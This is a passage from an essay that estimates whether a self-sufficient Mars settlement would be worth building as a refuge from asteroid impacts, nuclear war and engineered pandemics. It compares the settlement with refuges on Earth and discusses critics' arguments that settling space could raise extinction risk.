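| Full-scale nuclear war, high | 10% | 3% | 40% | 90% | 1 in 900 |
| Engineered pandemic, low | 8% | 1% | 2% | 20% | 1 in 300,000 |
| Engineered pandemic, high | 10% | 30% | 40% | 90% | 1 in 90 |

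The high estimate of the chance of an impact is the long-run average of one every 100 million years. The low estimate assumes that comets are the only remaining threat. It is the earlier figure of 1 in 4 million per century for comets wider than 1 km, divided by 30, Turchin and Green's ratio for 10 km objects. The 90 percent chance that an impact would kill everyone is close to Clark Chapman's certainty that nobody would survive, and the 10 percent chance reflects the view of Brian Toon and Carl Shulman that some people would.

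Most of the figures for war and disease come from Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at around 3 percent. They also cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put it at 5 percent and the chance of a nuclear war that permanently destroys humanity's potential at 0.1 percent. Ord's estimates imply that about one in 50 full-scale nuclear wars would have that result, which is within the range in the table.

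Forecasts on the website Metaculus implied a 7.6 percent chance that, before 2100, an engineered pathogen will cut the world's population by at least a tenth within five years. In a 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophes, the median estimates were 10 percent for an engineered pandemic that kills a billion people by 2100 and 2 percent for one that causes extinction. The probabilities in the high case for the pandemic multiply to 3 percent, which is Ord's estimate for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics. The 1 percent in the low case is a guess based on Beckstead's doubts.

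Nobody has published an estimate of how well a finished Mars city would do alone, so the figures for the settlement are guesses too. For the impact, multiplying the two low figures gives 1 percent, the bottom of Turchin and Green's range for submarines, and multiplying the two high figures gives 45 percent, far above the top of that range. The chance of survival is lower for the war and the pandemic because the people responsible could also attack or infect the settlement.

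For the impact, the gain is at most 1 in a million per century, mostly because such impacts are so rare. For the war and the pandemic, the most important input is the chance that everyone else dies or never recovers, which is 30 times higher in the high case than in the low one. The settlement's own chance of survival varies 20-fold, and the other two inputs vary much less.

The case for a Mars refuge this century therefore rests mainly on engineered disease, although speeches about it mention asteroids more often. One chance in 90 of saving the human future would be an enormous benefit, but a $20 billion refuge on Earth with a 10 percent chance of success would have about 1 chance in 330 in the same high case. The Mars refuge would be nearly four times as likely to save the human future, but it would cost at least 50 times as much. If refuges on Earth worked in half of these cases, adding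 Mars would gain half as much.

Shulman and Thornley suggest a way to pay for refuges without asking governments to put future generations first. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each to improve humanity's long-term prospects, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which they say would build extensive refuges. At that rate, Jebari's Moon colony would take more than 400 years to pay for, excluding running costs.

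### Dangers that settling space might create

The estimate includes only benefits, but some scholars think settling space would increase the risk of extinction. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney warns that weapons in space would make nuclear war on Earth more likely. He also worries that the technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could be used to steer them toward it. According to *Not so dark skies*, a critical reply in The Space Review, he concludes that people should not settle space at all, or at least not for several centuries.

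Bleddyn Bowen, who studies space warfare, writes in a review of Deudney's book that even a fairly small asteroid could destroy cities or alter the climate. He also describes Deudney's fear that the leaders of a habitat would tend to become tyrants, because their people would have nowhere else to live. Tyranny could make a settlement less valuable as a refuge, since humanity's future could still be mostly lost if the only survivors lived under a permanent dictatorship. Bowen does not accept all of Deudney's arguments but thinks advocates of space settlement should confront them.

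Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in 1994 that the ability to deflect asteroids could also be used to direct them at Earth. The argument is strong because natural giant impacts are so rare. If this ability created even a 1 in 100,000 chance per century of a deliberate giant impact, that would be ten times the natural risk. But a 10 km asteroid would be as hard to aim at Earth as to push away. Either would take a slow, conspicuous effort equal to about a million collisions like DART's. Smaller asteroids would be easier to move, and hitting Earth with one could kill many people without causing extinction. Countries may also develop this technology to defend Earth, whether or not anyone settles Mars.

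Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, argues that spreading through the universe could make annihilation more likely. As people spread, they would diverge in body, culture and belief until they were separate species. No government could police them across such distances, so each group would live in fear of the others, as Thomas Hobbes thought people do without a state. The philosopher John Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), quotes a longer paper by Torres, which concludes that "the longer the delay, the better" for space colonization.

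In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković (2019) replies that Torres treats a town on Mars and an empire spanning galaxies alike. Messages cross the solar system in minutes or hours, so Mars would be no harder to govern than many past empires. Wars between stars, he argues, would be slow and expensive, and defenders would have a huge advantage. He calculates that a weapon that destroyed the Milky Way by scattering its stars would need the energy from converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into radiation. He also objects that if diversity leads to war, Torres's argument would justify suppressing diversity on Earth as well.

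Ćirković is right that Torres's argument has little bearing on a single Mars settlement. Ćirković's confidence about the distant future is harder to justify, because it depends partly on the claim that our descendants will have outgrown aggression. If they haven't, spreading out could create new dangers as well as remove old ones.

### When a settlement would start to count

An off-world settlement protects humanity only once it can survive without Earth. Short disasters are a partial exception. Settlers with five years of spare parts, a ship and fuel could wait out a pandemic and then fly home, but a submarine crew could also wait it out, at a small fraction of the cost.

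Musk's schedule has the first uncrewed Starship landing on Mars in 2031 or 2032, and he has estimated that building a self-sustaining city would take 40 to 100 years. On that timeline, the city would be ready between about 2071 and 2132. It would cover at most 55 of the next 100 years, which cuts the high case for a pandemic from 1 in 90 to about 1 in 170, and possibly none of them. Refuges on Earth could be ready much sooner. In 2017 Turchin and Green thought that a navy could adapt its submarines in about three years and rebuild a retired one in about eight. They also expected engineered pandemics to become much more likely within 20 years, well before any Mars city could be self-sufficient.

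The case for leaving Earth is much stronger over hundreds of millions of years. The Sun brightens by roughly 1 percent every 100 million years, and in about a billion years it will probably make Earth too hot for oceans. On average, about ten asteroids or comets of Chicxulub size would strike in that time. If each had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone, people living only on Earth would have about a 3 percent chance of surviving all ten. Ćirković concludes that without extensive space technology, humanity can last only a tiny fraction of the time Earth stays habitable.

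Such technology might include giant sunshades to keep Earth cool or ways to deflect asteroids, so it doesn't have to mean settlement at first. But relying on one planet for a billion years would be reckless, and the Sun will eventually swell far too much for a sunshade to protect Earth.

The risk of a giant impact is no reason to hurry to build an off-world refuge. If one happens every 100 million years, the chance of one during a thousand-year delay is 1 in 100,000. Musk wants to hurry because civilization might collapse and lose the ability to leave Earth. But if the survivors took 30,000 years to rebuild, the chance of a giant impact in that time would be only about 1 in 3,300. The danger would be greater if they never rebuilt, but preventing the collapse would remove that danger and save billions of lives.

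### How much a rescue is worth

Parfit's argument values survival by the billion years that might follow. David Thorstad, a philosopher, points out in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that this future is worth so much only if humanity then survives the centuries after the rescue. If the chance of extinction in every century is r, the average number of further centuries is:

*expected centuries = (1 − r) / r*

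Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at 10 percent from artificial intelligence, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 0.1 percent from nuclear war, or about 13 percent together. If the risk stayed that high in every century, humanity would last about seven more centuries on average. A refuge that saved humanity from one disaster would therefore add about 700 years on average, rather than a billion.

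Supporters can answer that a second planet would lower the risk in every later century, too. A lasting settlement does have this advantage over a single lucky escape, but only against dangers confined to Earth. Suppose settlements removed all the risk from pandemics and nuclear war, but a hostile AI could still reach every planet. The total risk would fall to 10 percent per century, and humanity's expected future would grow from about seven centuries to nine.

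The future could still be very long if the danger is temporary. Perhaps people will learn to control AI and engineered disease within a few decades, after which the risk will fall to, say, 1 in 10,000 per century. Humanity could then expect to last about a million years, and a refuge that got humanity through the dangerous period would be worth over a thousand times as much as in the first case. But the refuge would have to be ready during that period, and a Mars city that became self-sufficient in 2071 or later might well be too late.
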